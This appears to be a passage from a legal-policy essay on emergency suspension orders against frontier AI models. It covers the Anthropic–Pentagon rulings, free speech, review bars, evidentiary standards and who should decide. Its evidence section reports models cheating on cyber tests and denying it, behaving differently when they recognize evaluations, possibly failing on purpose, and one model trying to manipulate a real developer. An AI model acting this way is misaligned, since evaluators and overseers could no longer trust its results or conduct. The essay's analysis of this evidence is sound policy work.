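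Anthropic won the California case. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin applied the *Mathews* test and found that the government should have heard from the company first. The government had officially justified its action in a four-page memorandum, which mainly warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its models during a military operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it couldn't access a model once the military had installed it, and that the military tested every new model before using it. Lin concluded that the company could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if given the chance.

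The government had also shown no urgency, since it controlled when it would install any future model. Lin accepted that real urgency can justify acting before a hearing, for example when a suspected terrorist group might move its money before the government could freeze it. She had already temporarily blocked the designation in March, calling it "Orwellian" to brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government, according to the extract in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*.

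Lin relied heavily on a ruling that the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, had issued nine days earlier. *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v United States Department of Defense* (Judge Garcia, 2026) concerned a maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company without first showing it the evidence or letting it reply. The court held that the government must first disclose the unclassified evidence and allow at least a written response, unless it gives a "particularized" reason why it can't wait.

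The Pentagon cited an older case in which the Supreme Court had allowed officials to seize a yacht without notice. A warned owner could have sailed the yacht away or hidden it. The Pentagon said that a warned company might hide its ties to a foreign government, but it didn't explain how Hesai, a publicly traded company already on the list, would do so. Garcia also refused to treat the missing notice as harmless, because nobody could know what Hesai would have said. A model that runs on its developer's servers differs from the yacht because the government can privately describe the flaw to the developer without making the model harder to switch off.

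Five weeks after *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic in its other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upholding the company's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain by two votes to one. The statute requires notice beforehand, but it lets the head of an agency delay the notice if there is an "urgent national security interest". Judge Gregory Katsas rejected the due-process claim because the department promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then gave the company a fair chance to contest it. He also thought the department had ample grounds for concern. Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped government users from performing tasks, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an ongoing military operation.

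In April, the judges refused to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. They wrote that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as urgent enough for "truncated statutory procedures", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. They weighed "the relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

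One panel of the D.C. Circuit can't overrule another, so lower courts have to follow both *Hesai* and *Anthropic*. Together they seem to mean that notice comes first unless the government has an urgent reason, in which case prompt notice afterwards may be enough. It is harder to say how much proof of urgency a judge will demand. *Anthropic* suggests that some judges will not demand much when the military is choosing its own suppliers. The government should have to show more when it suspends a model used by the general public, because the financial harm is no longer "relatively contained" and the government is doing more than declining to buy something. Judges may still defer to officials who describe a threat to national security.

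The ruling may not last. Judge Karen Henderson dissented without reaching the constitutional questions. She read the statute as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception, not at a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. CCIA warns that the majority's reading turns ordinary license terms into security risks. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the request was still pending as of November. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

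### Is suspending a model a restraint on speech?

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it happens. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional, even when the government invokes national security. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. If suspending a model is a prior restraint, courts would almost certainly strike down an order based on probable cause and issued without a hearing.

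A developer could argue that a chatbot mostly produces language, that people have a right to receive information, and that the developer shapes what the model will say. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written "constitution" of principles and values. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a challenge to export controls on publishing encryption source code, another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects such code. That precedent would help most against an order that stopped a developer from publishing its model's weights or code. It less clearly covers a service that runs the model and gives customers the results.

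The government would reply that it is restricting what a product does. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court let New York close a bookstore because customers were using it for prostitution, even though the closure also stopped the sale of books. A model that breaks into a computer network is doing something harmful, whether or not it also produces text. The order would also leave the developer free to publish its opinions and users free to ask another model.

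Which argument is better depends on why the government wants the order. The government has the better case if the danger is that a model carries out cyberattacks. If the danger is that the model explains how to make a pathogen, the order is about the content of its answers, and the developer's argument is much stronger. Even then, a court might allow an order that blocked only the dangerous answers, but it would be harder to justify one that stopped millions of harmless conversations to prevent a few dangerous ones.

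Recent rulings leave open how far free-speech protections apply to suspending an AI model. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban the video app, which had about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the law affected speech but accepted it because its purpose was to keep Americans' data from China, not to suppress any message. That reasoning helps the government, although in TikTok's case Congress had passed a statute and given the company months to comply. Also in 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruled at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. She declined to hold that the chatbots' output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, so a developer could probably raise its users' interests too.

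The Anthropic cases depended on a different First Amendment claim, retaliation. A company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took serious action against it, and that the speech was the cause. Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the opinion in which Katsas accepted the first two points but not the third. The Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for two years, even awarding it a contract worth up to $200 million, and acted only when the negotiations collapsed.

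The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California saw the same events as punishment. Days before the blacklisting, Hegseth had suggested declaring Anthropic essential to national security, and the department kept negotiating with it afterwards. Lin thought nobody who feared sabotage would behave that way. Her reading explains that conduct better, but Katsas's explains the timing. Suspending a developer's model after publicly attacking the developer would invite the same kind of lawsuit, so written technical reasons would protect the government as well as the company.

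### Would the FRONTIER Act's bar on early court review survive?

Under the FRONTIER Act, most court challenges would have to wait until the commerce secretary issued a final order, which could take up to 45 days. The Supreme Court's cases suggest that the length of the wait is a smaller problem than the lack of an independent check.

| Procedure | Deadline after the suspension | Independent check | Ruling |
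|---|---|---|---|
| Mine closure (*Hodel*) | 5 days to answer a request for relief | A court, once the secretary has answered | Upheld |
| Trainer's suspension (*Barchi*) | None for the hearing | None guaranteed before the suspension ended | Struck down |
| Banker's suspension (*Mallen*) | 30 days for the hearing, 60 more for the decision | A grand jury, before the suspension | Upheld |
| FRONTIER Act | 30 days from the developer's application | None before a final order | Untested |

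A court would probably accept the thirty days for a decision, since *Mallen* allowed ninety. The secretary's control of the hearing doesn't automatically make it unconstitutional either. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Court let a medical board investigate a doctor and then judge the case itself, because judges presume that officials are honest unless there is evidence of bias. A developer might have such evidence if the secretary had already declared that the model must go offline.

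Notice is another possible weakness. The bill requires notice first by default, with an exception for urgent dangers, which broadly fits *Hesai*. But a ninety-minute ultimatum by phone, with no evidence disclosed, would not satisfy the rule in *Hesai*. The government could reply that *Hesai* concerned a final decision, while a provisional order is temporary. *Doehr* makes that reply less convincing, because the Court treated even a temporary restriction on someone's property as a loss that required due process.

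The bar on court review is most vulnerable to a constitutional challenge when the secretary never issues a final order. In *Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to make companies go through an agency first, on the understanding that a court would eventually hear the case. In *Ewing*, the company likewise could not sue early to challenge the officials' finding of probable cause, but a court case followed every seizure. The FRONTIER Act does not guarantee a court case if the secretary lets a provisional order lapse.

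The bill's exception for constitutional claims is too narrow to solve this. It covers challenges to the statute itself, but apparently not claims that the secretary used a valid statute to punish a critic or skipped the notice without real urgency. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a gay man fired by the Central Intelligence Agency bring his constitutional claims even though the law blocked his other ones. It said that closing the courts to such claims altogether would raise a serious constitutional question. A judge might therefore read the FRONTIER Act's bar as not applying to constitutional claims, or strike down the bar in a case where the order had lapsed.

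The FRONTIER Act's bar on suing before the secretary acts would be much harder to defend if a court treated the suspension as a prior restraint. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court held that a censor must go to court promptly and prove its case there, and that any restraint before the judge rules must be brief. The FRONTIER Act instead leaves it to the developer to sue, and makes it wait for the secretary first.

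Congress could fix most of this by letting a developer ask a federal judge, within a few days of a provisional order, to rule on whether the danger was too urgent to give notice first and whether the order should stay in force until the hearing. The judge wouldn't have to decide yet whether the model was safe.

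## What evidence could show that a model is dangerous?

A red-flag petition describes what one person has said and done, such as a threat a relative heard or a gun an officer saw, and the judge has to decide whether that person is likely to act. A petition against a model would rest mostly on measurements of what the model can do. These could be more reliable than a witness's account of what a gun owner intends, but they would seldom show what anyone was about to do with the model, because the court wouldn't know who its users were.

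The petitioner would have four main kinds of evidence: capability evaluations, jailbreak demonstrations, misuse logs and incident reports. Misuse logs, the developer's records of suspicious requests, most resemble the threats cited in a gun petition because they can show a real person trying to cause harm. Incident reports describe past harm or near misses.

No single kind of evidence is enough. The petitioner would have to show that the model can do serious harm, that its safeguards don't reliably prevent this, and that attackers couldn't do similar harm with other tools. For an interim order, the petitioner would also have to show why the case can't wait for a hearing. In June 2026 the government had evidence of a jailbreak, but it published no evidence of how much Fable 5 added to what other models could do, or of what might happen if the government waited.

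### What the model can do

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, could break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model succeeded in 73 percent of attempts at the expert level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI also tested whether it could take over a simulated corporate network in thirty-two steps, which AISI estimated would take a person twenty hours. Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts and completed twenty-two steps on average, compared with sixteen for the next best model.

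The simulated network had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. A petition should be equally specific about what its tests support.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If three succeed, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent. But an attacker can keep trying, and a model that succeeds 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Ten failures wouldn't prove much, since a model that succeeds 25 percent of the time still has about a 6 percent chance of failing ten times in a row.

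The result also depends on how much the tester lets the model work. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a paper by AISI, describes tests with different limits on tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Recent models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. AISI warns that a model with a 5 percent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million. The average attempt at the higher limit cost about $10, which a serious attacker could easily afford. AISI keeps the limit at 2.5 million tokens for its long-running measure of progress so that it can compare models over time. That is reasonable for research, but a developer shouldn't be able to cite such a test as proof that its model is safe.

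Test results also depend on the model's tools and the form of the questions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about a testing configuration unless it says how testers elicited those capabilities. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) predicts that multiple-choice tests will misrepresent the real risks from dangerous knowledge, though it doesn't test this on weapons. Both sides should therefore have to disclose the prompts, tools, token limit and number of attempts behind every result.

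Most of these problems make a model look less capable than it is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. If a model fails a test, that is therefore only weak evidence that it is safe, while success on a realistic task is fairly good evidence of danger.

Scores can also be too high, because models cheat. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. If a model gets the hidden text through a mistake in the test, its score is weak evidence that it could break into a real network. The other side needs the full transcript of each successful attempt to check how the model succeeded.

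### From test scores to real harm

The best evidence on whether test scores predict real harm comes from biology, and it weighs against relying on scores alone. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off. The participants worked without human guidance for thirty-nine four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

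Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent) and generally got further through the steps. Across all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

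AI appeared to help novices much more on computer-based tests of similar knowledge. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. A judge who saw only this result would probably overestimate how much the models helped in a laboratory. But the laboratory trial can't show that a current model is safe, because it used models that are more than a year old and much weaker.

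This timing problem will recur in almost every case, because nobody will have run a trial like this on the model in question by a hearing two weeks after an interim order. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that large studies with human participants can take months, while frontier models advance from week to week. It proposes using results from older models to estimate, from a new model's benchmark scores, how much the model would help someone do harm. That is worth trying, but the estimate depends on how well benchmark scores track real harm, and the link looks weak in the laboratory trial. Hacking cases are easier because a simulated network resembles a real target much more closely than a biology quiz resembles laboratory work.

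### Models that recognize tests

A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, just as a gun owner may behave well in front of a judge. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. Each model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 76 and 89 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did better than its predecessors. These results show that models can recognize tests when asked to, but not that they behave differently when they do.

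Some evidence suggests that a model can behave better when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test designed to tempt a model into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For the older Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The comparison used a single environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

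A model that misunderstands a safety test may also look more dangerous than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did, and the results moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

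Developers don't always report how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 showed signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32 and 36 percent. Anthropic didn't say whether these choices made the model look better or worse. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

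All this weakens evidence about what a model would choose to do much more than evidence about what it can do. A model can hide a skill by failing on purpose, but it can't fake taking over a network unless it cheats, so the government can rely on a demonstrated capability with some confidence. A developer who argues that the model behaved well in testing has a weaker case.

Incidents can be evidence of danger because they may show conduct that nobody asked for. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI ran 122 tests with seven models on simulated networks in July 2026 and found nineteen unsanctioned actions in ten of them. In one case, Mythos 5 tried to manipulate a real software developer. This is serious evidence about what the model may do when left to work alone, but much weaker evidence about the product the public uses, because AISI tested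 Mythos 5 without its safety filters.

### Whether the safeguards have failed

A jailbreak demonstration proves that there is at least one way past the safeguards, but not how much harm it allows. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak could succeed without reaching anything dangerous. The company is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating jailbreaks. The current proposal asks:

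- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain the technique

The companies drafting this scale have an interest in making most jailbreaks look minor, but these are still sensible questions for a judge to ask. By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score low on the first question. It might score high on the last, because many people could think of asking a model to fix flaws in code.

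Logs could show whether anyone had used the technique. Anthropic introduced a thirty-day retention period for Fable customers' data, partly to investigate jailbreaks. If it deletes the data after that, records from June 12 would be gone by July 12, a day before the earliest hearing deadline under the FRONTIER Act timetable. An interim order should therefore require the developer to preserve its logs from the first day. Even complete logs might not reveal all misuse, since a technique that gets past the filters may also get past the monitoring. An absence of attacks also proves little when a model has been public for only three days.

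### How much the model adds

A model's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond the alternatives an attacker could use, is hard to measure. Testers should give the model and those alternatives the same tasks, tools and token limit. Most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

The debate over Mythos Preview shows how the comparison can go wrong. Some people argued that it was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to thirteen months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the earlier comparisons had used a weaker, internal version of Mythos Preview, and others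 had used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum, which hid the difference between them.

That lead was in exploiting software flaws, and Epoch AI found it much less clear that Mythos Preview was better at discovering them. Twenty-one organizations reported many more serious flaws in April and May than in 2025, but Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million worth of use, so they may just have searched harder. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A petitioner would need to specify which skill the petition is about, because the marginal risk could be large for one and small for the other.

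Whether evidence shows that a model is dangerous can depend on what the model is compared with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers variously compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous models or their competitors' models. If each new model only has to be about as safe as the last one, total risk can grow a great deal without any single model adding much.

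A statute could avoid this by separating two questions. The court could decide whether a capability is dangerous by comparing the model with what was available on a fixed date, such as a year earlier. It would have to look at what attackers can use now to decide whether suspending this model would protect anyone.

### Whether the harm could come before a hearing

How soon harm could occur depends on the kind of attack. Someone could use a hacking model within hours, so two weeks might matter a great deal. Building a biological weapon would take much longer. In the laboratory trial, few people completed the core tasks in eight weeks, even with all the equipment provided.

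An attacker could get instructions from the model in the first week and use them a year later, and suspending the model wouldn't take them back. The court should therefore ask whether attackers could get anything from the model before the hearing that they could still use later, as well as whether they could attack before the hearing.

The Atlantic Council essay on the Fable shutdown proposes a stricter test, requiring the government to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before suspending a widely used model. This would prevent orders based on speculation, but it would also prevent the government from acting before the first attack, which is the main purpose of a red-flag order. A better rule would require the government to give specific facts in writing about how quickly someone could misuse the model and why the developer couldn't respond in time.

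### Testing the same model twice

A developer can preserve the exact version of a model, and both sides can run the same test on it hundreds of times. If the government says that a jailbreak works in nine attempts out of ten, the developer can repeat the test to check that figure. These tests can expose some mistaken predictions, which is rarely possible in gun cases because a judge can't put a gun owner back in the same crisis to see what happens.

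The evidence has to come from the same system the order would suspend, and a model's name isn't enough to identify that system. AISI first reported that Mythos Preview couldn't complete a simulated attack on an industrial network. By June, according to Epoch AI, AISI reported that the version released in April had completed it in three of ten attempts. The parties would therefore need to preserve the model's weights, filters, tools and settings, and the hidden instructions the developer gives it.

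The developer holds most of the evidence that could show a model is dangerous. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. It proposes three levels of access. At the lowest, testers can only send requests and read the answers, with minimal information about the model. At the middle level, they get partial access and substantial information. At the highest, they can examine the model's internal workings and get comprehensive information.

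The middle level would probably be enough for most disputes about jailbreaks. The highest level would be justified if the dispute is over whether the model is hiding something, because researchers can sometimes find signs inside a model that it has recognized a test, even when its answers don't mention it.

The government may have secrets too. Its evidence could include intelligence about a foreign group, or a working attack that would be dangerous to publish. Workable disclosure rules might look like this:

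- On the day of the order, both sides preserve the model, the logs and all test records, including failed tests.
- Within two or three days, the government gives the developer the exact jailbreak and test setup, and the developer gives the government's testers and any court expert the agreed level of access.
- Each side gives the other full transcripts of its tests before the hearing. The developer removes users' names from the logs unless a user's identity matters to the case.
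- Lawyers and experts examine dangerous material in a secure room. The public gets a summary of what the tests found, without the instructions.
- If evidence is classified, the developer gets an unclassified summary that is detailed enough to answer. A judge may consider undisclosed intelligence for the short interim order, but can't base the longer order on it.
- If a party destroys evidence or refuses a reasonable test, the judge may assume that the result would have hurt its case.

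Several of these rules have precedents. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would let developers require outside auditors to work on site and limit what the auditors copy or write down. In criminal trials, the Classified Information Procedures Act lets judges approve unclassified summaries in place of secret documents. The rule against basing the longer order on undisclosed intelligence would be the most controversial, because the government might sometimes have to choose between protecting a source and keeping a dangerous model offline. But a developer can't correct a mistake in evidence it has never seen, which matters most when the order will last for months.

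The Atlantic Council essay warns that companies may stop sharing test results with the government if doing so can trigger enforcement. It recommends that review thresholds not depend on information that companies volunteer.

Mandatory incident reports could provide some of the evidence. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The EU's voluntary code of practice allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. An emergency-order statute could adopt that principle by letting a report start an investigation but requiring the government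 to prove the danger with its own tests.

### Illustration 1: what a positive test is worth

Suppose that 2 percent of frontier models are truly dangerous, and that a test detects 90 percent of the dangerous ones but also raises a false alarm for 10 percent of the safe ones. These figures are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
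|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Safe models | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 models that test positive, about 16 percent, are dangerous. The test is quite accurate, but safe models are so common that false alarms outnumber real detections by more than five to one. A judge who hears that the test is "90 percent accurate" could easily and mistakenly conclude that a model that tests positive is 90 percent likely to be dangerous.

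The chance that a model is dangerous after a positive test depends heavily on how likely it was to be dangerous before the test. If the government petitions only when it already has good reason for concern, perhaps 20 percent of the models it brings to court are dangerous. The same positive test would then mean a 69 percent chance that the model is dangerous.

Starting again from 2 percent, two positive results would raise the chance that the model is dangerous to about 62 percent, provided that the two tests' errors are independent. Repeating the same flawed test would add much less, which is a good reason to have a different team design the second test before the hearing.

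### Illustration 2: when acting on a small chance makes sense

A 16 percent chance of danger may still justify an order. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), Judge Posner proposed a formula for deciding whether to grant a temporary injunction. Applied here, *P* is the probability that the model is dangerous, and the judge should grant the order if

*P* × harm from wrongly refusing > (1 − *P*) × harm from wrongly granting.

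Suppose leaving a dangerous model online until the hearing would cause $20 billion of damage, and suspending a safe one would cost $1 billion. The expected losses are equal when *P* is 1/21, so the order is justified when *P* is above about 5 percent. A single positive test from the first illustration would be enough, even though about five in six such orders would suspend a safe model.

The $20 billion, however, must be harm that an interim order would prevent. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that anyone would use a dangerous model for such an attack before the hearing, the expected harm from waiting falls to $2 billion and the threshold rises to 33 percent. Meeting it would take two independent positive tests instead of one. Evidence about how likely an attack is before the hearing can therefore matter as much as evidence about the model itself.

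The formula is also easy to abuse, because both sides could find an expert to defend their figure. If the government claims that the model could cause $20 trillion of damage, the threshold falls to 0.005 percent, or one chance in 20,000, and almost no model could be shown to be safer than that. If the damage estimate stays at the original $20 billion but the developer claims that a suspension would delay medical discoveries worth $1 trillion, the threshold rises to 98 percent, and almost no evidence would justify an order.

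Other industries limit this problem by setting acceptable probabilities in advance. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely shouldn't happen more than once in a billion flight hours, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains. British nuclear regulators treat an annual risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant as unacceptable. Regulators can apply such figures because they have long experience with planes and reactors. Nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI model that precisely, but Congress could set a minimum probability and stop the parties from making up for weak evidence by claiming a larger disaster. It could also require each side to show, step by step, how the model or the suspension would cause the harm it claims.

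### How sure the judge should be at each stage

The second illustration seems to count against requiring clear and convincing evidence at the hearing. If that standard means about 75 percent certainty, it makes sense under Posner's formula only when a mistaken order does three times as much harm as a mistaken refusal. That assumption would be strange for a model that might help someone attack a power grid.

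The standard of proof should apply only to facts about the model, and the statute should set the acceptable risk of an attack. Clear and convincing evidence that a model lets amateurs take over hospital networks could justify an order even if the chance of an attack in the next month were only 3 percent, as long as that exceeded the limit set in the statute.

| What the petitioner must prove | Interim order | Hearing |
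|---|---|---|
| The model can do the harmful task | Probable cause | Clear and convincing |
| Outsiders can get past the safeguards | Probable cause | Clear and convincing |
| The model adds substantially to what attackers can already do | Probable cause | Preponderance |
| Waiting for a hearing would create a serious risk of harm | Preponderance | No longer needed |

Probable cause is enough for most of what an interim order requires, because nobody has had time to repeat the tests. Urgency needs stronger proof because it is the reason for acting before a full hearing. Michigan requires clear and convincing evidence of urgency in gun cases, but that standard is probably too high when the likely attackers are unknown.

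By the hearing, both sides will have had time to test the preserved model. If the government is right about the capability and the safeguards, it should usually be able to prove both clearly, so the high standard would mostly stop weak cases. The standard for marginal risk should be lower because that risk also depends on what unknown attackers can do with other tools, which more testing may not settle. The FRONTIER Act's "adequate evidence" standard would be too low for any of these facts at the hearing.

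Biology is the hardest case for this scheme, because the government can't run an eight-week laboratory trial before the hearing. It could instead ask independent specialists to check whether the model's instructions are correct, complete and hard to find elsewhere. Their findings could clearly prove that the model gives expert help with a weapon, even if nobody can say how many amateurs would succeed with that help.

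## Should a judge or an agency issue the order, and who may ask for it?

Most judges have never seen a capability evaluation, but under an AI statute they might have to decide whether one proves a model dangerous. This is the main reason to have a government agency issue the order instead. The main objection is that the same officials could both seek the order and decide whether the evidence is good enough, as happened when officials wanted Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. Both bills in Congress would have a cabinet secretary do both.

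### The case for each

A federal judge holds office for life, so a president can't fire one for refusing to issue an order. The judge hasn't gathered the evidence, doesn't buy software from the developer and isn't negotiating with it over anything else. This independence is especially valuable with AI because the government buys from, regulates and sometimes litigates against the same few companies. In June, nobody outside the administration could check whether the order against Fable 5 had anything to do with Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. A judge would also have required sworn evidence for that order.

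An agency's great advantage is that it can gather evidence itself, whereas a court has to wait for the parties to bring it. The agency's engineers can reproduce a jailbreak within hours. Because they test many models, they can also tell an alarming result from an ordinary one, while a judge might see only one such case in a career. The agency can read intelligence about who is using a model, and after the order it can keep testing and tell the developer whether a fix works.

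Speed and secrecy are weaker arguments for an agency than expertise, because judges can already act quickly and in secret. Florida judges hear red-flag petitions by telephone within a business day. Since 1978, ordinary federal judges have taken turns on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules in secret on requests to wiretap suspected spies and terrorists. Expertise is a good reason to let an agency investigate and bring the case, but a much weaker reason to let it decide the case.

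A judge who hears only one side is still a limited safeguard, because a judge's independence helps most once the other side can respond. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found seventeen significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign. The surveillance court had approved all four applications. Florida's judges grant nearly every interim gun order that the police request.

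### Four American systems

The Securities and Exchange Commission, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can each order a suspension before a hearing. Federal judges can too, under Rule 65(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, hears appeals of FAA orders.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Later review |
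|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC trading suspension | The SEC's opinion that investors and the public interest require it | The SEC | Ten business days | A petition to the SEC, which may refuse a hearing |
| DEA suspension of a drug registration | Imminent danger to public health or safety | The DEA administrator | None: it lasts until the case ends | A federal district court can dissolve it |
| FAA emergency order against a certificate | An emergency affecting air safety | The FAA administrator | None | The NTSB: five days on the emergency, sixty on the whole appeal |
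| Restraining order under Rule 65(b) | Immediate, irreparable injury before the other side can be heard | A judge | 14 days, normally extendable by up to 14 | A hearing as soon as possible |

The SEC has the lowest threshold for acting and the shortest deadline. It can stop trading in a stock if, for example, it suspects that someone is manipulating the price. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, the agency gives no warning, partly to protect companies whose stock it decides not to suspend. An agency investigating an AI model should be just as discreet, since news that the government was testing whether a model could help people make bioweapons would hurt the developer even if the tests found nothing.

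Review is the weak part of the SEC's system. Anyone harmed by a suspension can file a sworn petition to end it, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Summary suspensions pursuant to Exchange Act Section 12(k)(1)(A)*. But the SEC itself decides the petition, and the regulation sets no deadline for doing so.

The ten-day limit has also proved easy to get around. In the 1970s the SEC kept one company's stock suspended for over a year by issuing consecutive ten-day orders. A shareholder challenged this, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) that Congress had not given the SEC that power. More recently, the SEC suspended trading in fourteen companies based in Asia. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts* (2026) reports that in nearly every case a stock exchange followed with a longer halt, many of them with no end date. A deadline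 restrains only the body it applies to, so a developer would be no better off if an AI order lapsed and another official replaced it with an export control the next morning.

The DEA's record is the best evidence for involving a judge early. A pharmacy needs a DEA registration to sell opioids and other controlled drugs. Before revoking one, the agency normally has to explain its reasons, and the pharmacy can propose a plan to correct the problem, according to the DEA's *Administrative Actions*. In an emergency the agency can suspend the registration at once, but since 2016 it has had to find a "substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" of death, serious injury or drug abuse. Under the U.S. Code, the suspension continues until the proceedings and any court review are over, unless the agency withdraws it or a court dissolves it.

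In August 2019 the DEA suspended the registration of a West Virginia pharmacy that filled many prescriptions for Subutex, an addiction treatment that some people misuse. In *Oak Hill Hometown Pharmacy v. Dhillon* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia found that the agency had identified a suspicious pattern but did not claim that any particular patient had abused or resold the drug. The government's lawyer couldn't say exactly what evidence the administrator had considered before issuing the order. The judge dissolved the suspension nine days after the pharmacy asked.

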